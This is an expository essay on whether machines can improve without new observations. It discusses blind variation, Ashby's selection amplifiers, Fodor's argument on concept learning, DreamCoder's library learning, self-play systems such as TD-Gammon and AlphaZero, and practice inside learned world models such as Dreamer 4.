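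Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, defends Campbell but agrees that both sides had failed to define their terms. Simonton makes Campbell's claim more precise by describing an idea in terms of how likely it was to occur to the thinker, how useful it was, and how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. But if knowing an idea's usefulness beforehand makes the idea both less blind and less creative, then the tendency of creative ideas to be blind is hardly a discovery about psychology.

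In *Universal Selection Theory*, Cziko (1995) argues that Campbell's claim could have been false. In some possible world, people might gain knowledge through prayer, or the senses might imprint knowledge directly on the mind. Cziko also describes a real process that produces a fit without trying out alternatives. A locksmith can push a blank key into a lock, look at the marks the lock leaves, and file the key to match. Cziko therefore concedes that Campbell's claim is too strong if it means that every process that produces a fit must now work by selection. The remaining claim is that any process able to produce new complexity must have arisen through selection at some point.

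Multiplication is a good test of the view that every discovery needs trial and error. A child who multiplies 853 by 971 may get a number that nobody has ever written down, and does so without guessing. One reply is that the answer was already implied, so it isn't a genuine gain in knowledge, but this just defines "genuine gain" to exclude such cases. The other reply is that people originally found out how to multiply by trial and error. This historical claim might be false, but almost no evidence survives that could settle it. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, an essay that follows Campbell, openly "postulates" that earlier blind trials can explain every case of non-blind variation.

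Campbell also discussed the Logic Theorist, a 1950s program that proved theorems in logic. It kept any change that made a formula more similar to the theorem to be proved. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* examines a reading of Campbell on which even a fully deterministic program like this counts as blind, because its rule of thumb might fail. If "blind" only means "might fail", nearly every search is blind, and the word no longer distinguishes a search that takes 21 steps from one that takes half a million.

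Even if Campbell was right about history, an isolated machine could start with the results of other people's trials, which is consistent with Turing's remark about absorbed techniques. It could then run new trials internally wherever it can check the results exactly.

### Can a machine outplay its designer?

Ashby's 1952 article *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* argued that it can, if the designer builds in a source of random variation and a way of keeping whatever succeeds. The designer then has to know what counts as winning, but not which moves win. Many people thought a machine couldn't outplay its designer because it contains only what the designer put into it. A similar intuition underlies the argument that living things must have a designer greater than themselves.

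Ashby had already built a device that worked on this principle, the Homeostat. It had four connected boxes, each with a needle that was supposed to rest in the middle. Whenever the needles became unstable, the machine switched to another of about 300,000 combinations of settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. It stopped switching when the needles settled. Ashby had specified what counted as success but did not know in advance which combination would achieve it.

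Random variation is easy to produce. The identity cos²x + sin²x = 1 takes 13 symbols, and if each could be any of 50 signs, 73 binary choices are enough to write it down. Ashby calculated that if we read each molecule's swerve to the left or right as a binary digit, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce the identity more than a hundred thousand times a second. But they produce every false equation just as readily, so learning trigonometry requires selection. Ashby remarks that a child who learns mathematics becomes less productive and more selective.

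Ashby thought that machines could amplify selection much as a steam engine amplifies power. For example, somebody who needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green, makes a one-bit choice by picking Green. A secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the telephone directory, so the one-bit choice has led to a selection of 15.6 bits.

The amplification is real, but the extra information came from the directory, and somebody had to collect the numbers in it. A secretary with a blank directory would have to dial at random. Similarly, a stoker can power a whole factory only because the coal contains energy.

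Ashby later stated this limit as a general principle. In the 1961 paper *What is an intelligent machine?*, he held that people and machines can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. This principle still allows improvement in isolation, because an isolated chess program can process the rules it already holds. Ashby's amplifier also needs a criterion for when to stop. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, the person who chooses this criterion and builds the machine is the source of the intelligence it amplifies.

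### Information gained per trial

A search is much faster when the parts of a solution can be tested separately, as with the thief and the clicking lock. In Ashby's version, a problem has a thousand components with a hundred possible settings each. There are 100^1000 combinations to test, but testing each component alone takes 100,000 tests, or a little over a day at one per second. The best possible test halves the remaining options each time, like the questions about height at the fairground. Such tests would find the hidden string in 20 answers, and flipping one bit at a time comes very close.

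Many real tests are far less informative. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, describes a hypothetical business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions or billions of decisions, receives a single bit at the end, and cannot tell which decisions were responsible.

Natural selection is similarly limited. If half of a generation's offspring survive to breed, the survival of any one of them provides at most one bit about which genes are better. In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (1995), Robert Worden estimated that natural selection can add at most a few bits per generation to the genetic information that shapes a whole organism, and typically only a small fraction of a bit to any one part of it. He concluded that the genetic designs of human and chimpanzee brains differ by at most about 5 kilobytes.

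The physicist David MacKay got a higher figure in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), using a model that closely resembles the hidden string. A genome is a string of G bits, and its fitness is the number of bits in their good state. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains about one bit per generation. With sexual reproduction, it can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, because a child can combine good bits from both parents. For a genome of 100 million bits, that would be about 10,000 bits per generation. The two estimates measure somewhat different things, and MacKay's model leaves out most of biology, including how genes affect one another.

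Even the higher figure is slow when a generation takes twenty years. A computer can run MacKay's model for thousands of generations quickly because it can calculate each string's fitness. It couldn't calculate the fitness of real animals without an accurate simulation of their lives, and building one would already require a great deal of knowledge about the world.

Evolution is slow, but it produced brains, which learn much faster. A child who touches a hot stove learns from the pain within a second, without natural selection having to weed out careless children. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a fast inner learner inside a slow outer test. The inner signal can be wrong, as when people enjoy food that harms them, and then only the outer test of survival can correct it. If a machine is cut off from its environment and relies on a sense of quality it learned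 earlier, it still has the fast learner but no outer test to correct that sense when it is wrong.

### When small steps stall

A reliable score doesn't guarantee that small steps will reach the best solution. Cziko compares two searches. A farmer looking for the right amount of fertiliser can keep adding more until the yield begins to fall, because the yield has only one peak. But suppose a drug for high blood pressure works fairly well at a low dose, hardly at all at a medium dose and best at a high dose. A doctor who adjusts the dose a little at a time will settle on the low one, a local optimum, because every small change from it makes the result worse.

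A small change to the hidden-string puzzle creates many local optima. Suppose the 20 bits are divided into ten pairs. A pair scores two points if both bits are right, one point if both are wrong and nothing if only one is right. The correct string still has the highest score, 20. But if both bits of a pair are wrong, flipping either one lowers the score, so a program that flips one bit at a time and keeps only the flips that raise the score will never correct that pair. Starting from a random string, it ends with an average score of 15 and about five pairs completely wrong, and it finds the correct string only about once in a thousand attempts.

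The program could start again from another random string, or it could take bigger steps. There are 190 ways to flip two of the 20 bits together, and trying each of them once will fix every wrong pair. But the number of possible flips rises quickly with the size of the step. There are 15,504 ways to flip five bits and 184,756 ways to flip ten. If the score improved only when all 20 bits were right, the program would again have to guess complete strings.

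A laboratory that measures every result in the real world can get stuck on a local optimum as easily as a program that calculates its scores. How often this happens depends on the problem. Ashby thought many practical problems are fairly smooth, meaning that similar designs perform similarly, as is usually true of aircraft. Chess is rougher, since moving a rook by one square can turn a winning position into a losing one. Still, simple hill-climbing has worked surprisingly well in some games, including backgammon.

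Knowing how a problem is built helps more than taking bigger steps, as the no-free-lunch theorems suggest. A program that knows which bits belong together can repair all the pairs with ten double flips instead of 190. A program that keeps records can work out the pairs itself from how the score changes when it flips one bit and then another. But it must be able to represent the idea that two bits form a pair. A program whose hypotheses are all about single bits could collect the same records but could not infer the pairs from them.

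## Can a system build concepts it cannot yet express?

A program that cannot represent a pair of bits might try to build that concept itself. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children do something similar several times as they grow up. In his account, babies up to about two understand things by acting on them, for example by grasping, sucking and dropping them. Until about seven, children learn to use words and images for things they can't see, but appearances easily mislead them. If someone pours juice into a taller, thinner glass, a four-year-old will usually think there is now more. From about seven, children can undo the pouring in their heads and see that the amount is the same. From about eleven, they can also reason about what is merely possible. To find which mixture of several liquids turns yellow, they work through the combinations in order.

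Piaget held that each stage of development has a more powerful logic than the last, and that children construct it through action. Piattelli Palmarini, who organised a 1975 debate between Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky, reports that Piaget opened it with the thesis that people inherit only the functioning of intelligence, not the structures of thought. One of Piaget's examples was a child who counts ten pebbles in a row, rearranges them in a circle, and gets ten again. The child needs some objects to count, but the discovery is about counting, so any objects would do. A machine could make the same discovery by counting the items in a stored list in two different orders, but it would need pebbles and water to find out whether pebbles float.

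### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied to Piaget at the debate. His talk, printed in Piattelli-Palmarini's *Language and Learning*, was about the impossibility of acquiring "more powerful" structures. The argument has three premises:

1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what the concept applies to and testing it against evidence.
2. A learner can only test hypotheses that it can already express.
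3. A correct hypothesis about what a concept applies to already expresses that concept.

It follows that nobody can learn a concept that their existing concepts cannot express. In a typical experiment on concept learning, people see shapes and have to work out which ones are "daxes". Someone who concludes that a dax is anything small or red must already have had the concepts "small", "red" and "or". The evidence only changed how strongly they believed that this combination defines a dax.

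Suppose a child's logic has "and", "or" and "not", but nothing that means "all". The child can think that this swan is white and that one is white. But "all swans are white" also covers swans the child has never met, so no list of statements about particular swans means the same thing. To learn the meaning of "all", the child would have to test a hypothesis such as "'all swans are white' is true if each swan is white", and "each" is another word for "all". If Piaget's stages differ in the power of their logic, children can't get from one stage to the next by learning.

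Fodor later extended his argument to conclude that most everyday concepts are probably primitive, which means that nobody learns them. As Cain (2013) explains in *Learning, Concept Acquisition and Psychological Essentialism*, his reason was that philosophers and linguists have failed to define most of these concepts in simpler terms. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, note that this would make even "carburetor" innate, and they quote Fodor's admission from 1981: "I don't expect you to be convinced. I am not convinced myself." Fodor's original argument matters more for self-improving machines, because it doesn't depend on whether everyday concepts can be defined.

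If the argument is sound, a machine can't learn a richer language than the one it uses to describe its hypotheses. The same limit applies to a machine with a laboratory, because observations help it choose among hypotheses but don't extend the language it uses to state them. So the argument is no reason to think that isolated machines in particular can't improve.

Fodor's argument also covers only learning. He accepted that a mind might gain a concept in some other way, such as through brain growth or a blow to the head, but he didn't count this as learning because the concept would not come from evidence. A machine that changed its own code at random could also gain a concept it had been unable to describe, and keep it if an exact check showed that it helped. Campbell thought such blind variation was essential to all discovery. But a machine that deliberately writes the code for a new concept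 must already be able to express that code.

### Learning without testing a hypothesis

Some critics reject the premise that all concept learning is hypothesis testing. *Learning Matters* (Margolis and Laurence, 2011) describes a person who sees a black swan for the first time and forms the concept of one, a friend who explains how to make a pasta sauce, and a mechanism that detects two properties occurring together and automatically forms a concept combining them. Nobody in these examples proposes a hypothesis and then looks for evidence. Fodor worried that without hypothesis testing, learning a concept would be no different from acquiring it through a blow to the head. Margolis and Laurence answer that perception and language reliably produce concepts that fit the learner's surroundings, whereas a blow to the head would do so only by a miracle.

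They also think hypothesis testing can produce new concepts. For example, a dancer watches a class perform a complicated Scottish dance and corrects her description of it until only one step is missing. Spotting that step gives her all the evidence she needs, and only then does she put the full sequence together. So she didn't need the finished concept to learn it.

These examples show that people can learn concepts, but not that they can extend what they can express. Anyone with the concepts "black" and "swan" could already have combined them. All the examples also depend on observation, whether of a swan, a friend's words or a dance.

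Indigo buntings are a better candidate for learning something primitive. These birds migrate by the stars, and in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), the psychologist Susan Carey describes how they learn which way is north. A young bird finds the point around which the night sky turns and stores the pattern of stars there. In a planetarium where the sky turns around a different point, it learns the wrong north. Carey argues that the bird doesn't compare hypotheses or combine simpler concepts. But it does need to see the sky as a nestling, or it never learns.

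### Papert's perceptron

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher, argued at the debate that the more powerful a learning mechanism is, the less has to be innate. *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms* (Papert, 1980) uses the example of the perceptron, a simple learning machine that is shown black figures on a white background. Each of its many detectors covers only a tiny part of the picture and answers a yes-or-no question about that part. The machine multiplies each answer by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold. When a trainer tells it that its output was wrong, it adjusts the weights.

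Such a machine can learn whether a picture contains, say, fewer than four separate blobs, even though no detector sees a whole blob. This follows from a theorem by the mathematician Leonhard Euler. If the blobs on a grid have no holes, their number equals the number of black squares, minus the number of pairs of black squares that share a side, plus the number of two-by-two blocks of black squares. A row of three squares gives 3 − 2 = 1, and a two-by-two block gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. Each item counted involves at most four neighbouring squares, so small detectors are enough.

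Someone who didn't know the theorem could study the machine's wiring and find nothing that resembled the concept of number. Papert thought it was unclear whether to call number innate in such a machine. He accused Chomsky of declaring rules of grammar innate simply because Chomsky couldn't see how a child would learn them. Chomsky replied that he would gladly examine any explicit mechanism, but that AI had not proposed one that explained these rules. Language models have since learned grammar from text, though from far more words than any child hears.

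Fodor could answer that the perceptron didn't become able to express anything new, since every possible setting of its weights was available from the start. This is right, but it makes the limit much less worrying, because what a system can express may be very hard to see from its parts, even for its designers. The perceptron also doesn't need observations to learn about blobs, since a slower program that traces each blob and counts them exactly could replace the trainer.

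### From reciting numbers to understanding them

Carey's best-known reply to Fodor is about how children learn to count. Carey (2011) argues in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* that babies have some sense of quantity but no concept of exact numbers such as seven. They can keep track of about three objects at once and estimate larger quantities, but not precisely enough to tell 10 from 11.

Soon after their second birthday, American middle-class children can recite the first few number words and point to one object for each word. At first the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They then learn what "one" means, but take all the other number words to mean roughly "some". Seven to nine months later they learn "two", and after that "three" and "four". At this stage they still can't hand over five objects on request, even if they can recite the numbers to ten. Children take a year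 and a half to two years from their first recitation to understand what counting is for.

In Carey's account of the last step, the child has a mental model of a group of three and uses the word "three" for any group that matches it one to one. When the child counts such a group, the last word is also "three". This coincidence prompts the child to compare two previously separate sequences, the words in the list and groups that grow by one object at a time. The child concludes from the first few cases that each word in the list means one more than the word before. "Seven" now means exactly seven, although the child has no mental model of seven objects.

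Carey calls this process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The memorised words serve as placeholders, learned in order before they have meanings. She thinks adults do the same in science. Johannes Kepler suspected that the Sun somehow made the planets move. He named the force responsible *vis motrix* and gradually gave the name meaning by comparing the force with light and magnetism.

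Building a new concept relies on observation at several points. Children learn the counting list from adults, and Carey reports that people without one show no sign of representing exact large numbers. Kepler invented his own placeholder, but he was trying to explain the observed motions of the planets. The comparison itself, however, can take place in thought. In one course that Carey describes, children who believe that a grain of rice weighs nothing have to explain how fifty grains can weigh something. They already know that fifty grains have weight, so they can find the contradiction by thinking about it.

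### Does bootstrapping assume what it explains?

In *Innate and Learned* (2014), the philosopher Georges Rey argues that Carey hasn't answered Fodor. He objects that a child has to understand an analogy to use it, and that the child's few examples fit infinitely many rules. They fit "each word means one more", but also "each word means one more up to four, and two more after that". A child who settles on the correct rule must already have been able to express it. Bootstrapping would then presuppose the expressive power that Carey uses it to explain. Rey accepts that bootstrapping can increase what he calls "functioning psychological expressive power", the range of concepts a child can actually use.

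Carey answers that any concept a person ever acquires was "possessed" beforehand in Rey's sense, so this kind of possession explains nothing. For her, the relevant question is whether a concept is available for thinking. She concedes, however, that nobody yet knows what logic babies have. If it proved strong enough to define the whole numbers, she would withdraw her claim that learning to count increases expressive power.

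A computer model that Piantadosi and others published in 2012 shows that a strong enough logic would be enough to learn what number words mean. The model starts with concepts for groups of one to four, the order of the number words, and some general operations. It then receives groups of up to ten objects with the correct word for each. After considering more than 11,000 hypotheses, it finds a rule that works for all of them: if there is one object, answer "one"; otherwise take one object away, find the word for the rest, and answer with the next word in the list. The model also passes through stages much like a child's. Carey finds the search unrealistic, especially because the researchers gave the model only fifteen building blocks, all of them relevant. A child knows much more, and including that knowledge would add far more hypotheses to try.

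Her own evidence includes Alex, an African grey parrot who could already label groups of one to six objects. Researchers taught him to name the numerals 7 and 8, and then that 7 is bigger than 6 and 8 is bigger than 7, but never showed him which quantities the new words referred to. They then tested him without telling him whether his answers were correct. He gave the right word when they first asked him how many objects were in a group of seven, and over the next two weeks he did better than chance with both new numbers.

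Alex had therefore learned something without feedback on it. But, as Carey points out, what he had learned was equally consistent with "seven" meaning any number above six. He was right because his earlier training suited the new case, so his success depended on a good prior. His success doesn't refute Rey, because Alex must have had some way to represent "one more". Rey's distinction seems the best way to settle the dispute. Bootstrapping may greatly increase what a mind can use without changing what it could express in principle.

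### When a language can already express everything

For many machines, the limit on what they can express in principle hardly matters. Rule and Piantadosi point out that some systems have no expressive power left to gain. A system is universal if it can carry out every computation that any computer can. Ordinary programming languages are universal if memory is unlimited, and so is rule 110, a cellular automaton of the same simple type as rules 30 and 54. A machine that can write its own programs in such a language can already express any concept that amounts to a computation, including the concept of a pair of bits. Fodor's argument implies that the machine can't learn a richer language, but as far as anyone knows, no machine could have one.

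Rule and Piantadosi think that human minds are universal too, since people can learn such languages and reason about them. Fodor had considered an idealised mind with unlimited time and memory but limited concepts. Rule and Piantadosi think real minds are limited in time and memory, but not in concepts.

A mind that can combine at most five symbols at a time cannot directly express a concept that takes six. But if it names two groups of three symbols, it can express the concept by combining the two names. It can also name groups of names, so three layers of five cover 125 of the original symbols, though the mind never handles more than five at once. Fodor knew that such abbreviations help, but set them aside because a mind with unlimited memory wouldn't need them.

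Names also make concepts easier to find. Suppose a programming language has ten instructions, and the program that solves a problem is twelve instructions long. The language can already express this program, but there are a trillion sequences of that length. If the program runs the same four-instruction routine three times, and a simpler task needs the routine only once, a machine can find the routine by searching 10,000 sequences for a solution to the simpler task. Once the routine has a name, the language has eleven symbols and the solution to the original problem is three symbols long, so the machine has to search only 1,331 sequences.

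A system can also express a concept without knowing whether anything fits it. An isolated machine with no stored reports of kangaroos might describe one perfectly by chance and still have no reason to think such an animal exists.

### Programs that add to their own library

DreamCoder, a program Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds up named routines in this way. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) describes its cycle. While "awake", DreamCoder tries to write programs that solve a set of tasks, using its current library of routines and a neural network that suggests where to search. While "asleep", it looks for parts that its successful programs share and adds the useful ones to the library. It also trains the network on the tasks it has solved and on "dreams", new tasks it makes by combining routines at random.

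*Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) gives the rule for deciding which routines to add. DreamCoder tries to make this total as small as possible:

L(library) + Σ L(programᵢ | library)

The first term is the length of the library, and the others are the lengths of the solved programs when written using it. Suppose five programs each contain the same four instructions. Writing them out every time takes 20 symbols, while storing them once and using a one-symbol name takes 4 + 5 = 9. If only one program contains them, storing them takes 5 symbols instead of 4, so the system doesn't add them to the library.

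The library and the network improve each other. *Dr. Boot* (2025) explains that a more specialised library produces richer dreams, which train a better network. The network then solves more tasks, and the solutions provide material for the next library. On a small scale, improvement makes further improvement easier. In Dietterich's terms, this is symbol-level learning, because DreamCoder could have written all of these programs from the start, given unlimited time.

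A larger library can make some programs harder to find. With the eleventh symbol from the earlier example, a search for a twelve-instruction program that doesn't use the new routine must cover about three times as many sequences. DreamCoder builds its library from solutions it has already found, so it can miss a routine that would help only with tasks it hasn't solved. *Synthesizing DSLs for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) instead addresses whether any library could give every task a solution, and proves that an algorithm can always decide this for certain classes of language.

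Later systems apply the same idea to larger problems. *VeriBase* (2026), which describes a way to build theorem libraries for checking software, lists several. Stitch finds shared routines more efficiently, and LILO adds a language model that helps write programs. LEGO-Prover and DreamProver store lemmas, small theorems that help prove larger ones. A proof checker can confirm every lemma before it enters the library, so these systems can test new lemmas without observing the world.

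DreamCoder needs very little observation once it has its tasks. It can check a program exactly by running it and comparing the result with the required output, and each dream comes with a correct answer because DreamCoder wrote the program that produced it. But people chose the tasks, and the tasks determine which routines are worth naming. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies the harder case where a learner must choose routines without knowing what tasks will come next. How much this matters for an isolated machine depends on the subject. A routine for long division will be useful whenever the machine has to divide, but one that captures what made past audiences laugh may become useless as tastes change, and the machine would have no way to detect the change.

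## How far can practice inside a simulation go?

DreamCoder builds its library from tasks that people have to choose. A program that plays a game against itself doesn't need a list of tasks, because every new opponent it produces is a new task, and the opponents get stronger as the program does. The rules also determine the result of every game exactly. Games are therefore the most favourable case for improvement without observation.

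### Backgammon from a blank network

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) used a very weak learning method to see how far it would get. Their program used a small neural network to give each board position a single score. After each roll of the dice, the program scored the position that each legal move would produce and played the move with the highest score. The network's 3,980 weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, all started at zero. This gave every position the same score, so the scores did not distinguish good moves from bad ones.

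To improve their backgammon network, Pollack and Blair added random noise to its weights and had the mutant play against the original, the champion. In their first version, a mutant that won more than half the games became the new champion. The networks improved quickly, then declined to mediocre play. Luck decides many games of backgammon, so a worse network could easily win a short match and replace the champion.

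They made two changes to prevent this. The networks now played in pairs of games with the same dice rolls but swapped sides, so two identical networks would always win one game each. A successful challenger also no longer replaced the champion, whose weights instead moved a twentieth of the way towards the challenger's:

champion ← 0.95 × champion + 0.05 × challenger

At first, a challenger had to win three games out of four. The researchers raised this to five out of six after 10,000 generations, and to seven out of eight after 70,000.

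Pollack and Blair measured the network's progress by playing it against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The network did not learn from these games. It won none of them at the start, about a third after 20,000 generations and 40% after 100,000. The best network they evolved won about 45%. Successful challengers became more common as the champion improved, although Pollack and Blair had expected them to become rarer. A small change to a good network usually leaves most of its moves the same, and the few that differ may exploit a weakness in the original.

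The researchers had decided when to raise the standard by watching this one run. When they started ten more runs with the same timetable, only one produced a competitive network. In another ten runs, the standard rose automatically whenever more than 15% of challengers had been succeeding, and all ten produced competitive networks. The automatic rule uses only results from inside the program, so a better procedure was enough to fix the failures without more observation.

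Pollack and Blair wanted to explain the success of TD-Gammon, a program by Gerald Tesauro of IBM. TD-Gammon also played against itself, but it learned from every move. Suppose it gives White a 60% chance of winning, but only 55% after the next move. The first estimate was probably too high, so the program lowers it slightly. At the end of the game, it adjusts its last estimate towards the actual result. Over many games, the results affect its estimates for earlier and earlier positions, back towards the opening.

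Tesauro had earlier trained another network, Neurogammon, on experts' recorded games and given it hand-made measures of a position. It won the backgammon championship at the 1989 Computer Olympiad. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that a network given only the raw board reached about the same level after playing 200,000 games against itself. Adding Neurogammon's hand-made measures made the self-taught program much stronger. A later version, which also looked ahead, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. Self-play could therefore replace the experts' games, but the program still benefited from the expert concepts built into the hand-made measures.

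TD-Gammon also led experts to correct how they played certain opening rolls. For thirty years, nearly all of them had left a piece exposed on these rolls in the hope of gaining an important point. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move. A few top players tried it and did well, and the old move virtually disappeared from tournaments.

Pollack and Blair thought their network roughly matched Tesauro's early ones, so they credited its success mainly to self-play and the nature of backgammon. Tesauro disagrees in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998). A self-taught network the same size as theirs won 55.7% of its games against PUBEVAL, while theirs won 40–45%. Tesauro estimates that this gap is about as large as the one between an average player and a world-class one. He also repeated the hill-climbing experiment and reached a win rate of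 only 41%.

Tesauro suggests that the hill-climbing network's weights stayed so small that it could do little more than add up a fixed value for each piece on each point. It couldn't learn that holding a certain point is useful early in the game and a burden later. This is only a hypothesis, but the two methods get very different amounts of information from a game. A match gives the hill-climber at most one bit of information about thousands of simultaneous changes, while TD-Gammon adjusts its estimates after every move. Both programs had the same rules and simulated dice, so the difference came from how they learned.

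### Learning from search

Go and chess programs have gone much further by combining self-play with looking ahead. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al.) describes AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind gave the rules of Go but no human games. Its single neural network starts with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability p for each move and a value v estimating who will win.

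Before each move, AlphaGo Zero explores 1,600 possible continuations in a process called tree search. At each step of a continuation, it follows the move with the highest total of

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 50% and move B 10%. After the search has tried A nine times and B not at all, the bonus U is 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, leaving out a common factor. If their Q values are equal, the search tries B next, which may turn out to be the better move.

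AlphaGo Zero plays each move with a probability π that depends on how often the search visited it. The rules then give the game a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Afterwards, training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large if the network's prediction of the winner was far off. The second is large if the network gave a low probability to moves that the search favoured, and the third discourages very large weights. In the example, if the search favoured B, the network will give B a higher probability next time. The next search therefore starts from a better guess and can use its 1,600 continuations to explore more promising lines. Its results then become the next training target.

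A random network is a poor guide at first, but even random games end with a winner. Positions near the end are the easiest to evaluate because few moves remain. Once the network evaluates them well, a search from a few moves earlier can rely on those evaluations, and so on back towards the opening.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11. AlphaGo Master had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60 to 0 online.

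Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network to imitate expert players. This network played better at first and was always better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, overtook it in playing strength within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and later chose some variations that professionals had not known. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

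In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. In chess, it overtook the leading program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It also won 90 of 100 games against the shogi program Elmo, and 60 of 100 Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

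The four hours are a little misleading, because 5,000 specialised chips were generating games at once. A single chip would have needed more than two years. During play, however, AlphaZero examined far fewer chess positions than Stockfish, about 80,000 a second compared with 70 million, because its network directed the search to the most promising moves.

### Why it works, and what it leaves unchanged

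The rules of a game already determine which moves are good, and search makes some of this information usable. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of the time. This was close to the rating of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that had used search to beat the European champion. Training had therefore stored the results of much earlier searching in a network that could choose a move without searching. With search, the same network was rated 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would beat the complete program about once in 200,000 games.

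Epiplexity measures this kind of learnable structure. The method depends on a game's rules to determine exactly which position follows from each move, so the program can look ahead, and exactly who has won.

AlphaGo Zero's way of learning did not improve with practice. It used the same search and training formula, both written by people, throughout training. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to show that an approach can be both general and strong. This description fits the algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and a network that had mastered chess could not play Go. By Chollet's standard, self-play produced very high skill without making the learner more efficient. The improvement is also limited because nothing can beat perfect play, which most experts believe leads to a draw in chess.

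### Practising in a learned world

Most tasks don't come with rules for predicting what will happen next, but a system can learn a world model, a simulation of an environment, from experience. DeepMind's MuZero, which followed AlphaZero in 2019, learned its own model for looking ahead. The model predicted only what the search needed, which was the reward, the likely winner and the promising moves, rather than every detail of the next position. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. It also learned to play dozens of Atari video games.

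MuZero still played real games of chess during training, which gave it the legal moves and the results. Its learned model replaced the rules only inside its search. A stricter test would give a system recordings of an environment and then no further access to that environment.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft by practicing inside a simulation. Dreamer 4 never played the actual game during training. Obtaining a diamond requires a player to gather wood, make tools, and dig for better materials, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

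It first learned to predict how recorded videos of the game continue, including what happens when a player acts. Only a small part of the video needed a record of the player's actions. Dreamer 4 then learned to imitate the recorded players and to predict when they would complete a task. Finally, it practised inside its own model. Each practice run started from a recorded situation, and the model then generated the consequences of Dreamer 4's actions, along with the rewards. A separate part of the network estimated the value v of each imagined situation. If R is the return that the imagined sequence leads the system to expect from a situation, the advantage of an action there is

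A = R − v

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

Dreamer 4 was the first system to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It relied instead on recordings of other people's play, and succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. OpenAI's VPT had also learned from recorded play. Dreamer 4 used a hundredth of the data that VPT did, yet performed substantially better. Its predecessor, Dreamer 3, had obtained diamonds without any human recordings, but its training included up to 100 million steps in the real game, according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023).

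Dreamer 4 practices without new observations or an exact way to check its results. Its model of the game or its predictions of reward may be wrong. It can still become better than the players it learned from by combining actions in ways that no recorded player did. But if no recording shows what happens when a player mixes two materials, and nothing similar suggests the answer, Dreamer 4 can't find out by practicing.

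Practice can even make a system worse, because learning in a model favours actions whose value the model overestimates. Suppose 100 plans would each earn 10 points in the real game, and the model estimates each one with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 2. If a learner picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will on average be about 15 points, but the plan will earn 10. With 10,000 plans, the highest estimate will average nearly 18 and the plan will still earn 10, because the extra searching only finds a larger error. The problem is worse if some plans are unlike anything in the recordings, because the model makes larger errors about those plans and the learner therefore tends to choose them.

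Errors also build up. If each imagined step had one chance in a thousand of going wrong, about 90% of 100-step sequences would be free of errors, but only about two in a billion 20,000-step sequences would be. Hafner and colleagues designed the model's training to stop small errors from accumulating, and they start each practice run from a recorded situation to keep it near the data. They also penalise Dreamer 4 for moving too far from its imitation of human players. This penalty makes practice safer but also limits how far Dreamer 4 can depart from what people have already done.

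*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of world models, warns that a confidently wrong model can be worse than none. It recommends using evidence from the real environment to keep correcting both the model and the system that practises in it. An isolated system can't do that. It can check its model against recordings held back from training, but these may not cover the situations its new behaviour leads to.

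### Going round in circles

Even exact rules don't guarantee steady progress, because beating one opponent doesn't show that a player would do better against others. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, explain how two competing populations can end up repeating old strategies. For example, a simulated predator might catch its prey by chasing it. The prey learns to dodge, so the predator learns to wait at the side where the prey dodges to. The prey then does best to run straight ahead again, and the predator goes back to chasing. Each change helped against the current opponent, but both end up with the strategies they started with.

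One remedy is to keep an archive of old opponents and test every new player against all of them, which prevents players from forgetting how to beat them. But in earlier experiments with predator and prey robots, robots that trained against the whole archive did better against its members but were less effective overall than robots that trained without it, because they had overfitted to the archive.

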